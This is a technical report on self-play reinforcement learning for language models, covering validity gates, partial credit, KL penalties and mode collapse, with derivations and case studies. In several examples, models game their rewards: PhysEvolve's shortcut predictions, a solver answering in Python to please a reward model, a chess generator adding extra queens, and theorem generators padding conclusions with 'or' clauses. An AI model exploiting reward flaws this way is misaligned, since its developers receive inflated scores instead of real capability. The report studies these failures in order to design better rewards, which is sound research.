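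These results all come from single runs of one 3-billion-parameter model on one verification tool. Scores in the main run stayed between 80.5% and 82.0% over its last 500 steps, so 81.5% isn't a lucky peak, but it's unknown how much a repeated run would differ. The fine-tuning stages changed the amount and mix of data at the same time, so it's impossible to say what caused the jump from 2.8% to 26.6%.

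### The dispute over partial credit

The obvious answer to starvation is to reward partial progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible, because an all-or-nothing reward doesn't register progress towards a solution. In programming, the share of tests passed is a natural form of partial credit. *Beyond Binary* (2026) warns that simply counting passed tests misdirects training, and weights them by difficulty instead. With a simple count, a program that passes eighteen easy tests and fails the two that matter would score 0.9.

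*SEVA* (2026) also argues for partial credit, in a system that checks whether sources support factual claims. It reports that five to seven of every eight responses typically earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward, and concludes that the learning signal vanishes. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a group with one to three successes has unequal rewards, which a group-relative update can learn from. Starvation is much more severe in ANCORA's untrained model.

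Yang's objection to partial credit concerns groups in which every output fails. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't change the model in that case, but partial credit ranks the failures against each other, and that ranking may have little to do with how close each one is to a verified program. In exploratory runs, he gave points for features such as properly closed code blocks, required clauses and loop annotations. Final performance repeatedly got worse, and the generator's entropy often fell. These runs weren't a controlled comparison, and Yang offers the rule as a design principle drawn from experience.

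*PhysEvolve* (2026) gives a more concrete example of the danger. Its basic self-play system rewarded predictions about moving objects for being close to the correct answer. On one type of task, the average reward was 0.373 although no prediction was exactly right in 100 rounds. On two others, it was 0.664 and 0.787, with exact accuracy below 7%. The model had learned shortcuts, such as repeating an object's initial velocity or choosing the middle option.

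*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains when partial credit backfires. In its simplest model, where outputs don't influence one another, training pushes each output up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A common, mediocre output can therefore be reinforced much more than a rare, excellent one, and training can stall around the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time.

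The numbers below are invented, except for the 0.4% success rate. Each row represents a single output. In this example, an output that is well formed but fails verification receives partial credit of 0.3.

| Output | Probability | Push, all-or-nothing | Push, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0.4% | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Well formed, not verified | 30% | −0.001 | +0.062 |
| Malformed | 69.6% | −0.003 | −0.065 |

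With partial credit, the push towards the well-formed failure is about 17 times as strong as the push towards success. This supports Yang's rule for models like his at the start of training, which produce acceptable-looking code far more often than verified code. But the calculation assumes that training sees every possible output in proportion to its probability. With groups of eight, the all-or-nothing column would be an average that includes a great many groups with no success, which give no push at all. Partial credit gives a signal much more often than the reliable all-or-nothing reward, but that signal may point the wrong way. The choice depends on whether learning to write well-formed failures also makes verified programs more likely. If it does, partial credit can help despite the table.

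The small penalties that Wei and colleagues use in Self-play SWE-RL give the generator limited partial credit. Suppose a group has four bugs that fail the consistency checks and receive −1 each, and four consistent bugs that the solver never repairs and that receive −0.8 each. Relative to the group average of −0.9, the consistent bugs score +0.1 and the inconsistent ones −0.1, so the generator learns to prefer consistent bugs even though the solver repaired nothing. Some versions of the group-relative update also divide by the spread of the rewards, which would enlarge these scores to +1 and −1. Under ANCORA's reward, all eight tasks would receive 0 and the generator would learn nothing.

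Yang's case against grading doesn't easily apply to these penalties. The points he tried rewarded surface features of an answer, while the consistency checks run the code and establish that a repair exists. A generator needs to produce valid tasks whether or not the current solver can solve them, so a reward that separates valid tasks from invalid ones helps train it.

ANCORA's failures suggest that it would have benefited from such a signal. Its algorithm removes rejected specifications before comparing the rest, so the update doesn't directly discourage them. Another passage in the paper describes keeping them in the group with zero reward, which would discourage them only when another specification in the group earned 1. To address the runs where validity collapsed, Yang proposes the reward V · U − λ(1 − V), where V is 1 for a valid specification and 0 otherwise, U measures how useful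 its difficulty is, and λ sets the penalty for being invalid. He didn't test it, and Wei and colleagues didn't test their reward with only the penalties removed, so the value of a small validity penalty remains unknown.

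## Language Self-Play: what a KL penalty does with and without a gate

Language Self-Play has no validity gate, and its designers rely on a KL penalty to keep the generated tasks meaningful. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, wanted to improve a model without any training examples. They took one language model with 3 billion parameters and trained it to write instructions under one prompt and to follow them under another. Each round works like this:

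1. The model writes a batch of instructions.
2. It answers each instruction several times.
3. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores every answer.
4. As solver, the model learns to prefer answers that beat the average for their instruction.
5. As generator, it receives minus that average, so instructions with badly scored answers earn the most.

Most of the instructions have no single right answer, so the generator is rewarded for a low average score instead of a low solve rate. Kuba and colleagues call this version LSP-Zero because it is a zero-sum game, in which the generator loses whatever the solver gains.

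The generator's prompt forbids requests that a language model can't carry out, but no later step enforces this. A contradictory request gets the same reward as a hard one if the answers to both score equally badly. Kuba and colleagues write that the KL penalty plays a "pivotal role" because it prevents the generator from producing meaningless adversarial text.

Language Self-Play prints three generated instructions, which get less feasible over time. After 500 iterations, the generator produced a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in student-led projects. After 1,000, it produced a request for a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answers described the last two as challenging, "if not impossible". Three examples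 can't establish a trend, but they show a weakness in the argument for the KL penalty. All three are fluent requests of a kind the starting model could easily have written, so penalizing drift from that model does little to discourage them.

### Results, and a later reward for quality

Kuba and colleagues compared the trained models with the base model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. They counted ties separately, so the base model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself.

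| Starting model | Win rate before self-play | After LSP-Zero | After LSP, with the quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained by reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

LSP-Zero gained nearly as much from the base model as ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions did, so an ungated generator can provide useful practice, at least for a while. LSP-Zero gained nothing when it started from the stronger model. With 805 instructions, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points, so the rise from 40.9% to 43.1% is weak evidence of further improvement. The largest gain was on Vicuna, a part of the benchmark with only 80 conversational instructions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%.

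These results don't test the claim about the KL penalty. Kuba and colleagues report no run without it and no count of infeasible instructions.

Even with the KL penalty, the game in some experiments eventually turned into what Language Self-Play calls "adversarial nonsense". In the paper's example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python because one reward model scored that highly. Language Self-Play therefore has the reference model grade each instruction and answer together on a seven-point scale, and adds this grade to both players' rewards. The paper reports that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

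The quality reward makes the game less adversarial, but it isn't a validity gate, which would give a broken request no reward. Only two of the seven quality points concern the instruction, one for an identifiable task and one for clear, specific wording. The submarine request could earn both. The other five concern the answer, so an impossible request should lose some of them, which discourages such requests a little. But the generator receives the sum of the difficulty and quality rewards, so if a request lowers the solver's average score by three points and the quality grade by two, the generator's total reward still rises.

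### The best response to a KL penalty

The effect of a KL penalty on broken tasks follows from a short derivation. Let π(x) be the probability that the generator writes task x, π_ref(x) the same probability under the reference model, and R(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[R(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over the generator's own output. The best π follows in three steps:

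1. Define π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives R(x) = β log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best generator.

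At the optimum, each task's probability is therefore proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(R/β). This multiplier is very sensitive to reward when β is small and stays close to 1 when β is large.

In the example from the start of the report, the reference generator's output was 60% unsolvable, 30% easy (p = 0.8) and 10% hard but solvable (p = 0.25). If the solve rates are again known exactly, the gate gives unsolvable tasks a reward of 0, and β = 1, then the three weights are 0.6 × e^0 = 0.600, 0.3 × e^0.2 = 0.366 and 0.1 × e^0.75 = 0.212. Their sum is 1.178, so unsolvable tasks make up 0.600/1.178, or 50.9%, of the optimal output. The other rows use the same method.

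| Reward for an unsolvable task | β | Unsolvable | Easy | Hard, solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 (no gate) | 0.1 | 98.6% | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| 1 (no gate) | 1 | 73.8% | 16.6% | 9.6% |
| 0 (gate) | 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 98.5% |
| 0 (gate) | 1 | 50.9% | 31.1% | 18.0% |
| −1 (gate with penalty) | 1 | 27.6% | 45.9% | 26.5% |
| −5 (gate with penalty) | 1 | 0.7% | 62.9% | 36.4% |

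Without a gate, the KL penalty only slows and limits the drift towards unsolvable tasks. These tasks have the highest reward, so their multiplier is the largest at every β, and their share always ends up above the original 60%. A stronger penalty brings the share closer to 60%.

With a gate, a strong KL penalty makes it harder to eliminate broken tasks. The penalty is the obvious way to follow Wei and colleagues' advice to keep the generator near its starting behaviour, but here half of that starting behaviour remains as broken tasks. At β = 0.1, the gate removes almost all of them.

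The reward for a rejected task matters most when β is large. Lowering it from 0 to −1 multiplies the odds of an unsolvable task by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 at β = 1. Lowering it to −5 leaves almost no unsolvable tasks and hardly changes the balance between easy and hard tasks that the gate alone produces. Reducing β also removes the unsolvable tasks, but it removes nearly all the easy ones too. A developer who wants valid tasks with a spread of difficulty should therefore consider a larger penalty for rejected tasks before a smaller β.

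A large penalty is suitable only if the gate rarely rejects sound tasks. With a success gate and eight attempts, the solver fails every attempt at a hard task (p = 0.25) about 10% of the time. If each such failure brought a penalty of 5, the expected reward for a hard task would fall to 0.15, less than the 0.20 for an easy one, and the generator would learn to write easy tasks. A verifier gate that accepts hard tasks even when every attempt fails avoids this problem.

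### Choosing β

The optimum depends on R and β only through their ratio, R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that suits rewards between 0 and 1 may therefore not suit Language Self-Play, whose rewards come from a reward model with its own scale.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests thinking about the share of valid output that a developer wants instead. If valid outputs earn 1 and invalid ones 0, and the reference model's output is valid with probability A, then a target share μ requires

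β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A))

Reaching 90% valid tasks requires β = 0.38 if 40% of the reference model's tasks are valid, but β = 0.23 if only 10% are. The same β can therefore lead to very different proportions of invalid tasks with different reference models.

The formula for the optimum also shows when Kuba and colleagues are right about meaningless text. Suppose that one in a million of the reference model's outputs is gibberish, and that gibberish gets a reward 1 higher than everything else. Gibberish then makes up 2% of the optimal output at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. A sufficiently strong penalty can suppress something the reference model almost never writes, but fluent requests for impossible things start with a much larger share of the reference model's output.

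These figures describe where training would end if the solver did not change. In practice the solver improves, which changes the rewards, and training may stop long before the generator reaches the optimum. This may be why LSP-Zero gave useful results without a gate. The figures also assume a fixed reference model. If developers replaced it with the latest generator after each round, the multipliers would compound, and ten completed rounds at β = 1 would give the same result as one at β = 0.1.

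### When every task in a group fails the gate

If the gate rejects all eight tasks in a group and each receives a reward of 0, the equal rewards give no training signal. Only the KL term then affects the generator, pulling it back towards the reference model.

This pull helps if the reference model writes valid tasks more often than the current generator does. If the reference model rarely writes them, the pull leads the generator back to writing few valid tasks. When 40% of tasks are valid, 1.7% of groups of eight contain no valid task. When 5% are valid, 66% of groups contain none, so most groups would train the generator only to resemble the model it started from.

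A group of eight unsolvable tasks gives the generator the same update with or without a gate, because all eight rewards are equal, at 0 with the gate and 1 without it. The gate matters in mixed groups, where it gives unsolvable tasks the lowest reward instead of the highest. A flat penalty of −1 doesn't help when every task in a group is rejected, because the rewards are still equal. Those groups provide a signal only if the reward distinguishes between kinds of failure, as the two penalties in Self-play SWE-RL do.

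Some versions of the update divide scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes a flat penalty less useful in mixed groups too. If one task in eight passes, its score is then √7, or about 2.65, whether the rejected tasks received 0 or −5. The larger penalty in the table above therefore has an advantage only when the update omits this division.

### Implementations in which the penalty doesn't pull

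The KL term can also have no effect because of how the code computes it. A model can generate too many different texts to calculate the divergence exactly, so training estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators, each placed in either the reward or the loss. The simplest estimator is log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), averaged over the model's own samples. Subtracting it from the reward gives, on average, the intended pull toward the reference model.

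Putting the same logarithm directly into the loss does not pull the model back toward the reference model. Its gradient pushes every sampled output's probability down in the same way, however far that probability has drifted. Because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. When Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math this way, several runs became unstable.

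The loss Kuba and colleagues give for Language Self-Play has this form. If their code matches the equation, the penalty had no systematic effect, and something else kept the instructions meaningful, perhaps the generator's prompt or the length of training.

GRPO puts a different estimate of the KL penalty in the loss. Shah and colleagues found that training with it was stable, although its gradient differs from the intended one. In a simple choice among kinds of task, its average gradient is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's outputs and heavily penalizes giving little probability to anything the reference model writes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum for that case as π(x) = β · π_ref(x)/(Λ − R(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities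 add up to 1.

In the worked example at β = 0.1, this formula gives 93.3% unsolvable tasks without a gate and 7.9% with one, compared with 98.6% and 0.3% under the standard formula. At β = 1, the results of the two formulas differ by less than two percentage points. The gate still determines whether the share of unsolvable tasks rises or falls, but a small β removes fewer of them than the standard formula predicts.

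### When the reward and the penalty fade together

Even a correctly computed KL penalty can become too weak to reverse a collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) studies this in models that may decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and abstaining earns 0. The gate in this setup is the model's own choice between answering and abstaining, not a check on a task, so the comparison with task generators is only an analogy.

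If the model answers with probability s, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty on that choice both contain the factor s(1 − s), so both shrink toward zero as s does. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, on questions that the model still answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. At the end of training, the measured reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10^(−10).

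The same factor appears if s is the share of valid tasks and a single setting in the generator controls that share. Suppose the reference model's share is 40%. If the generator's share has fallen to 10%, the KL penalty pulls the setting back with a strength of 0.16β. At 0.1%, the pull is only 0.0065β, about 25 times weaker, although the generator has drifted much further.

In the abstention experiments, the reward pushed the model to abstain, because answering everything lost points on average. A gated reward, by contrast, pushes a generator away from rejected tasks, so near-total rejection would need another cause, such as a faulty update or a sudden change in the gate. Recovery would then be slow but not necessarily impossible, since Che and colleagues saw one 7-billion-parameter model start answering again after answering almost nothing for roughly 6,000 steps.

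The opposite divergence doesn't contain the vanishing factor. In the example above, its average pull at 0.1% validity would still be about 0.4β. But training estimates that pull from the generator's own samples, and nearly all of it comes from the rare valid task, so the pull towards validity is still close to zero in a group with no valid tasks.

### Whether the penalty protects variety

A KL penalty might protect variety, which a gate doesn't do. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the penalty prevents collapse. Their generator takes a correct step from a math solution and tries to introduce an error that a second model won't notice. It receives 1 if the second model misses the error, 0 if the second model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct.

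Their proof uses the exponential factor in the optimum derived above. That factor is always positive, so if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", where support means the set of outputs with non-zero probability.

The proof is correct but guarantees very little, because a standard language model gives every possible text a non-zero probability with or without a KL penalty. To be useful for training the solver, a kind of task has to turn up often enough to practise on, and the proof doesn't guarantee that. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens, and they set the coefficients of both the KL penalty and an entropy bonus to only 0.01. At the optimum with those two terms, a difference of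 1 in expected reward multiplies the odds of one output over another by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

They also had another safeguard against narrow training data, which may matter more in practice. Half of the second model's data was faulty steps from both current and earlier versions of the generator, so the model kept training on old errors after the generator had changed. Solvers guided by the trained model scored 3.4 points higher on average than those using the strongest comparable method. This result supports the overall system but doesn't measure how varied the generator's errors were.

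GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum itself is often narrow, so even perfect training would reduce variety. One reason is that small differences in reward become very large differences in probability when β is small. Another is that, at the optimum, two outputs with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so changing β can't make the rarer one relatively more likely.

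Both sides can be right. For example, the reference model might write two families of valid tasks equally often. If their solve rates are 0.25 and 0.35, their gated rewards are 0.75 and 0.65.

| β | Share of the harder family | Share of the easier family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Juneja and colleagues proved that the easier family never disappears. But at β = 0.01, the value R-Zero used, it accounts for about one task in 22,000. A generator that wrote 8,000 tasks per round would usually write none from that family, even though the two families' solve rates differ by only ten percentage points.

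The comparison holds the solver fixed. If the solver trains on the harder family and its solve rate there rises above 0.35, the easier family earns the higher reward. The generator could then switch to the easier family, which might produce variety over time but little at any one moment. The switch might take a long time, though, because the generator would by then almost never sample that family.

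### Collapse beyond what the optimum predicts

GX-Chen and colleagues also asked a 3-billion-parameter model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. In most of these runs, that number was 1, which the base model already preferred.

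The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a mild initial preference should stay mild. Some of the collapse must have come from training itself, unless the base model almost never wrote 2. One plausible cause is chance. If the model happens to sample more 1s in early groups, training reinforces them more often, and a small β does little to reverse the change.

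Dymetman found a related problem in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Its outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 sequences. The nine whose first and last symbols match are valid and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. As β approaches zero, the theoretical optimum approaches the base model restricted to valid sequences, which keeps the base model's variety among them.

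Dymetman then trained a model that couldn't represent this target, because its third symbol depended only on the second and not on the first. Such a model can satisfy the rule reliably by repeating one symbol, as in 000. In the main example, three sequences of this kind made up 97% of the output at β = 0.2, and 000 alone made up 97% at β = 0.1.

Over eight random base models, the trained models at β = 0.02 had these averages:

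- Validity was 0.996, so almost every output passed the check.
- Entropy was 0.23, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely sequences. In the main example, the target's entropy was about 2.0, equivalent to seven or eight.
- Total variation distance from the target was 0.70. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The best model of the same restricted type that Dymetman could find had a distance of 0.36.

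The experiment shows that validity under a KL penalty doesn't guarantee any variety, but it doesn't show that a better objective would give both. When Dymetman trained the restricted model to cover the target instead, its average validity was only 0.43, so it would fail a validity gate more than half the time. Large language models are also much more flexible than this model, although even they can't represent every valid-only target exactly.

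Even without the restriction, a model that could represent the target collapsed when training started from the base model with a very small β, because the steep early reward for validity led it to a single sequence. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This suggests lowering β gradually from a moderate value when training a task generator.

### Changing the target instead of β

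Several proposals try to protect variety by changing what training aims for. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), makes all sufficiently good outputs equally likely at the optimum. In each batch, it picks as an anchor z the good output that the reference model finds most probable. Any other good output y then receives

R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

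The second term compensates for y's lower probability under the reference model. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. On a creative question-answering task, MARA averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25.

Among tasks that pass the gate, MARA gives the highest reward to those with the lowest probability under the reference model. These unusual tasks may be exactly the right ones for training the solver, but tasks that exploit a flaw in the checker are probably unusual too, so a task generator trained with MARA would risk learning to produce them. The method therefore seems better suited to an exact verifier than to a language-model judge.

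*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward. On this account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so common outcomes receive less reward and the model's probabilities become proportional to the original rewards. A KL penalty can then mix this distribution with the reference model.

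With no KL penalty, and with the worked example's three kinds of task as the outcomes, the method would turn gated rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.75 into 0% unsolvable, 21% easy and 79% hard tasks. Without a gate, 51% of tasks would be unsolvable, so the method preserves some variety but doesn't replace the gate. Developers also have to decide what counts as one outcome. If each exact wording counts separately, a generator can look varied while rephrasing the same problem.

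A third group of methods replaces the divergence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, build a target distribution over each group of sampled outputs and train the model to cover it, using an approximation of the opposite divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to the standard KL divergence. But changing only the divergence in the penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, GX-Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training lost variety with either direction of KL, because the rewards and the reference model also shape the target.

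## Self-Guided Self-Play: collapse among tasks that pass the gate

A generator can deteriorate even when every task that earns a reward is valid. The clearest evidence comes from theorem proving in Lean, a language in which software checks every proof. If the solver's proof passes, the theorem follows from its premises, so a task can't pass the success gate through a lucky guess or a wrong answer key. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with such a gate for about 200 rounds, far longer than most earlier experiments, and found that its theorems became convoluted and less useful.

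Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed Lean problems, called targets. The solver, the generator and a third model called the Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for Lean. Each round works like this:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the generator writes one related theorem that should be easier.
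2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Guide, which stays frozen, scores the quality of each new theorem.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of problems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
5. The generator trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the Guide's score.

### The reward and the Guide's score

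If s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed and G is the Guide's score, the generator receives

- 0 if s is 0, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch
- G · (1 − s) otherwise

The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (1) or not (0). If the complexity is 3 or 4, G is 0. Otherwise

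G = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

The maximum is 8. A conclusion that joins several unrelated claims with "or" counts as complexity 3 or 4, so it earns nothing. The theorems in this table are invented, and none is among the easiest 30%.

| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | G | Proved | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful, one simple claim | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 of 8 | 5.25 |
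| Directly useful, one simple claim | 4 | 0 | 7 | 4 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated to the target, one simple claim | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Directly useful, many unrelated claims joined by "or" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| Directly useful, one simple claim | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

Because the formula adds relevance and neatness, a neat but irrelevant theorem still gets half of the maximum score. If it is also hard, it can earn as much as a useful theorem of moderate difficulty.

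### More solvable theorems, less progress

To test the Guide, Bailey and colleagues ran SGS without it and rewarded the generator only for difficulty. After about 4 million generated proofs, this generator began writing many more theorems that the solver could prove and learn from, but the solver made less progress on the targets. Over 80% of the new theorems ended in a chain of claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The new theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

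The generator probably settled on conclusions joined by "or" because adding another claim this way can't make a true theorem false. It can therefore keep lengthening the conclusion without making the theorem unprovable, while the solver has to find the one claim that follows from the premises. This makes the theorem harder without adding any mathematics. It resembles a strategy that Wei and colleagues described in theory, in which a generator keeps lengthening one kind of task.

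The effect on the solver was much smaller than the effect on the theorems. Bailey and colleagues estimated how many targets each version would eventually prove by fitting the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the number of proofs generated so far and R(C) is the share of targets proved at least once. R₀ is the starting share, C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness, and A is the limit that it approaches. The fitted limit was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

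When they refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the limit varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so they treat smaller differences cautiously. The gap of 1.6 points is only just above that threshold. If the curve without the Guide is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. Refitting one run also doesn't measure how much a repeated run would differ. The version with the Guide had proved more targets at every point in training, which is better evidence for the Guide. It probably helps, but only modestly over a run of this length.

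### Why the target matters

Bailey and colleagues also compared SGS with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets and with two simpler generators.

| Version | Generator trained | Generator sees a target | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | No | Yes | No | Better than ordinary training, worse than "No Guide" |
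| No target | Yes | No | No | No better than ordinary training |

Freezing the generator kept its theorems from becoming convoluted, but the solver soon learned the kinds it wrote, and fewer were still hard enough to train on. Training then became close to ordinary training on the targets.

The generator that saw no target received a fixed prompt asking for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove more targets. This run also lacked the Guide, so the fair comparison is with "No Guide", where the generator saw a target. Showing it a target was enough to turn no gain over ordinary training into a clear one. The full system's limit was 7% above that of ordinary training, so showing the generator a target contributed more than the Guide did.

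SGS also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved, but it generated about twice as many proofs (8 million, compared with 4 million). As the solver got closer to its first proof of a target, more of the related theorems became suitable for training. This would happen if those theorems were helping the solver reach the target, but also if the solver were simply improving at that topic.

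### When the solver becomes too predictable

The generator can also lose its reward when the solver changes. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-relative method, the solver's entropy fell quickly, so it gave nearly the same answer each time. Its eight attempts at a theorem then tended to succeed or fail together, and solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. A theorem at either extreme gives the generator no reward, so it stopped learning. The system's fitted limit was essentially the same as CISPO's without a generator.

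The generator's reward can fall sharply even if the solver's average success rate doesn't change. Without the Guide and the 30% rule, the expected reward for a theorem with true solve rate p is 1 − p − (1 − p)^8. If p is 0.5 for every theorem, the generator receives 0.50 on average. If p is 0.99 for half of the theorems and 0.01 for the rest, the average success rate is still 50%, but the generator receives only 0.04 on average.

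Bailey and colleagues avoided this by choosing the simpler solver update in the list above, which learns only from correct proofs of harder problems. The solver's entropy stayed stable, and the generator learned to write theorems with a range of solve rates. They suspect the two effects support each other, because moderately hard theorems seem to keep the solver's proofs varied. They also suggest a method like CISPO could work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty on the solver, but they didn't test either.

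Either measure would have to work over very long runs. An entropy bonus can also reward useless variety. A solver might earn the bonus by rewording the same failed proof, which would leave its solve rates at 0 and 1.

The same pressure exists outside Lean. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that in the Absolute Zero system, entropy fell during training and was lower for the solver than for the generator. Allen and Stäblein (2026), in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, trained two 0.5-billion-parameter models on arithmetic puzzles. In one run, the solver eventually solved almost every generated puzzle, and the generator's reward fell to zero. In another, a batching bug discarded all the solvable puzzles whenever a step produced fewer than eight, so the generator was rewarded on only 29% of steps. Fixing the bug restored the reward but didn't make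 the final solver better. These were small, single runs, but they show why developers should log solve rates and the share of valid tasks at every step, because the bug didn't show in the solver's scores.

### Different questions that need the same skill

The most extreme loss of variety under an exact check comes from chess. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) rewarded a generator for positions with a single best move that is hard to spot. Chess engines checked both properties. With this reward alone, the generator soon produced the same high-reward puzzle repeatedly, and this often happened even with an entropy bonus. The generator also learned to raise its reward and its entropy by adding pieces, such as a second white queen.

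Feng and colleagues fixed this by withholding the reward from any puzzle whose position or solution was too similar to that of an earlier one. They also gave no reward to a board with more pieces of any kind than a game starts with. With these and other safeguards, such as a KL penalty, the share of suitably surprising puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. In chess, developers can measure similarity directly from the board and the winning moves, but two math questions that look different may need the same method.

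*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem in which a farm's rabbits and chickens have 35 heads and 94 legs in total, and the solver must find how many of each there are. A question that counts the wheels on cars and motorcycles uses different words but the same two equations. R-Zero penalizes only similar wording within a batch, so its generator can ask both questions, or repeat a question from an earlier round, without being penalized.

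To measure this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share it labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell. The increase is more informative than the percentages themselves, which are probably too high because Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer "duplicate" when in doubt and whenever two questions used the same core technique.

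Their remedy, R-Diverse, changes how the system measures similarity and what it compares:

- A code model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. A second model turns the program into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. The farm and the vehicles then look alike.
- The generator pays a penalty if a new question is too close to any one question from earlier rounds, or to all of them on average.
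- About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget older skills.

With R-Diverse, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. The table shows average math scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.6 before training.

| Method | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse without the memory of earlier rounds | | 49.6 |
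| R-Diverse without the program-based comparison | | 50.5 |

R-Zero lost nearly all of its improvement, while R-Diverse kept improving. R-Diverse's memory accounts for about 3 points of its final score, and its program-based comparison for about 2. The gap after five rounds was smaller with 8-billion-parameter models, where R-Diverse scored 56.5 and R-Zero scored 53.1.

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's majority-vote answer key, so it still has no validity gate. One of the fifth-round questions that Li and colleagues print to show growing difficulty has no solution. It defines a number n as "super-divisible" if, for every divisor d of n, dividing φ(n) by d leaves a prime remainder. (φ(n) is the number of positive integers up to n that share no factor with n except 1.) But 1 divides every n, and dividing by 1 always leaves 0, which isn't prime, so no number can be super-divisible.

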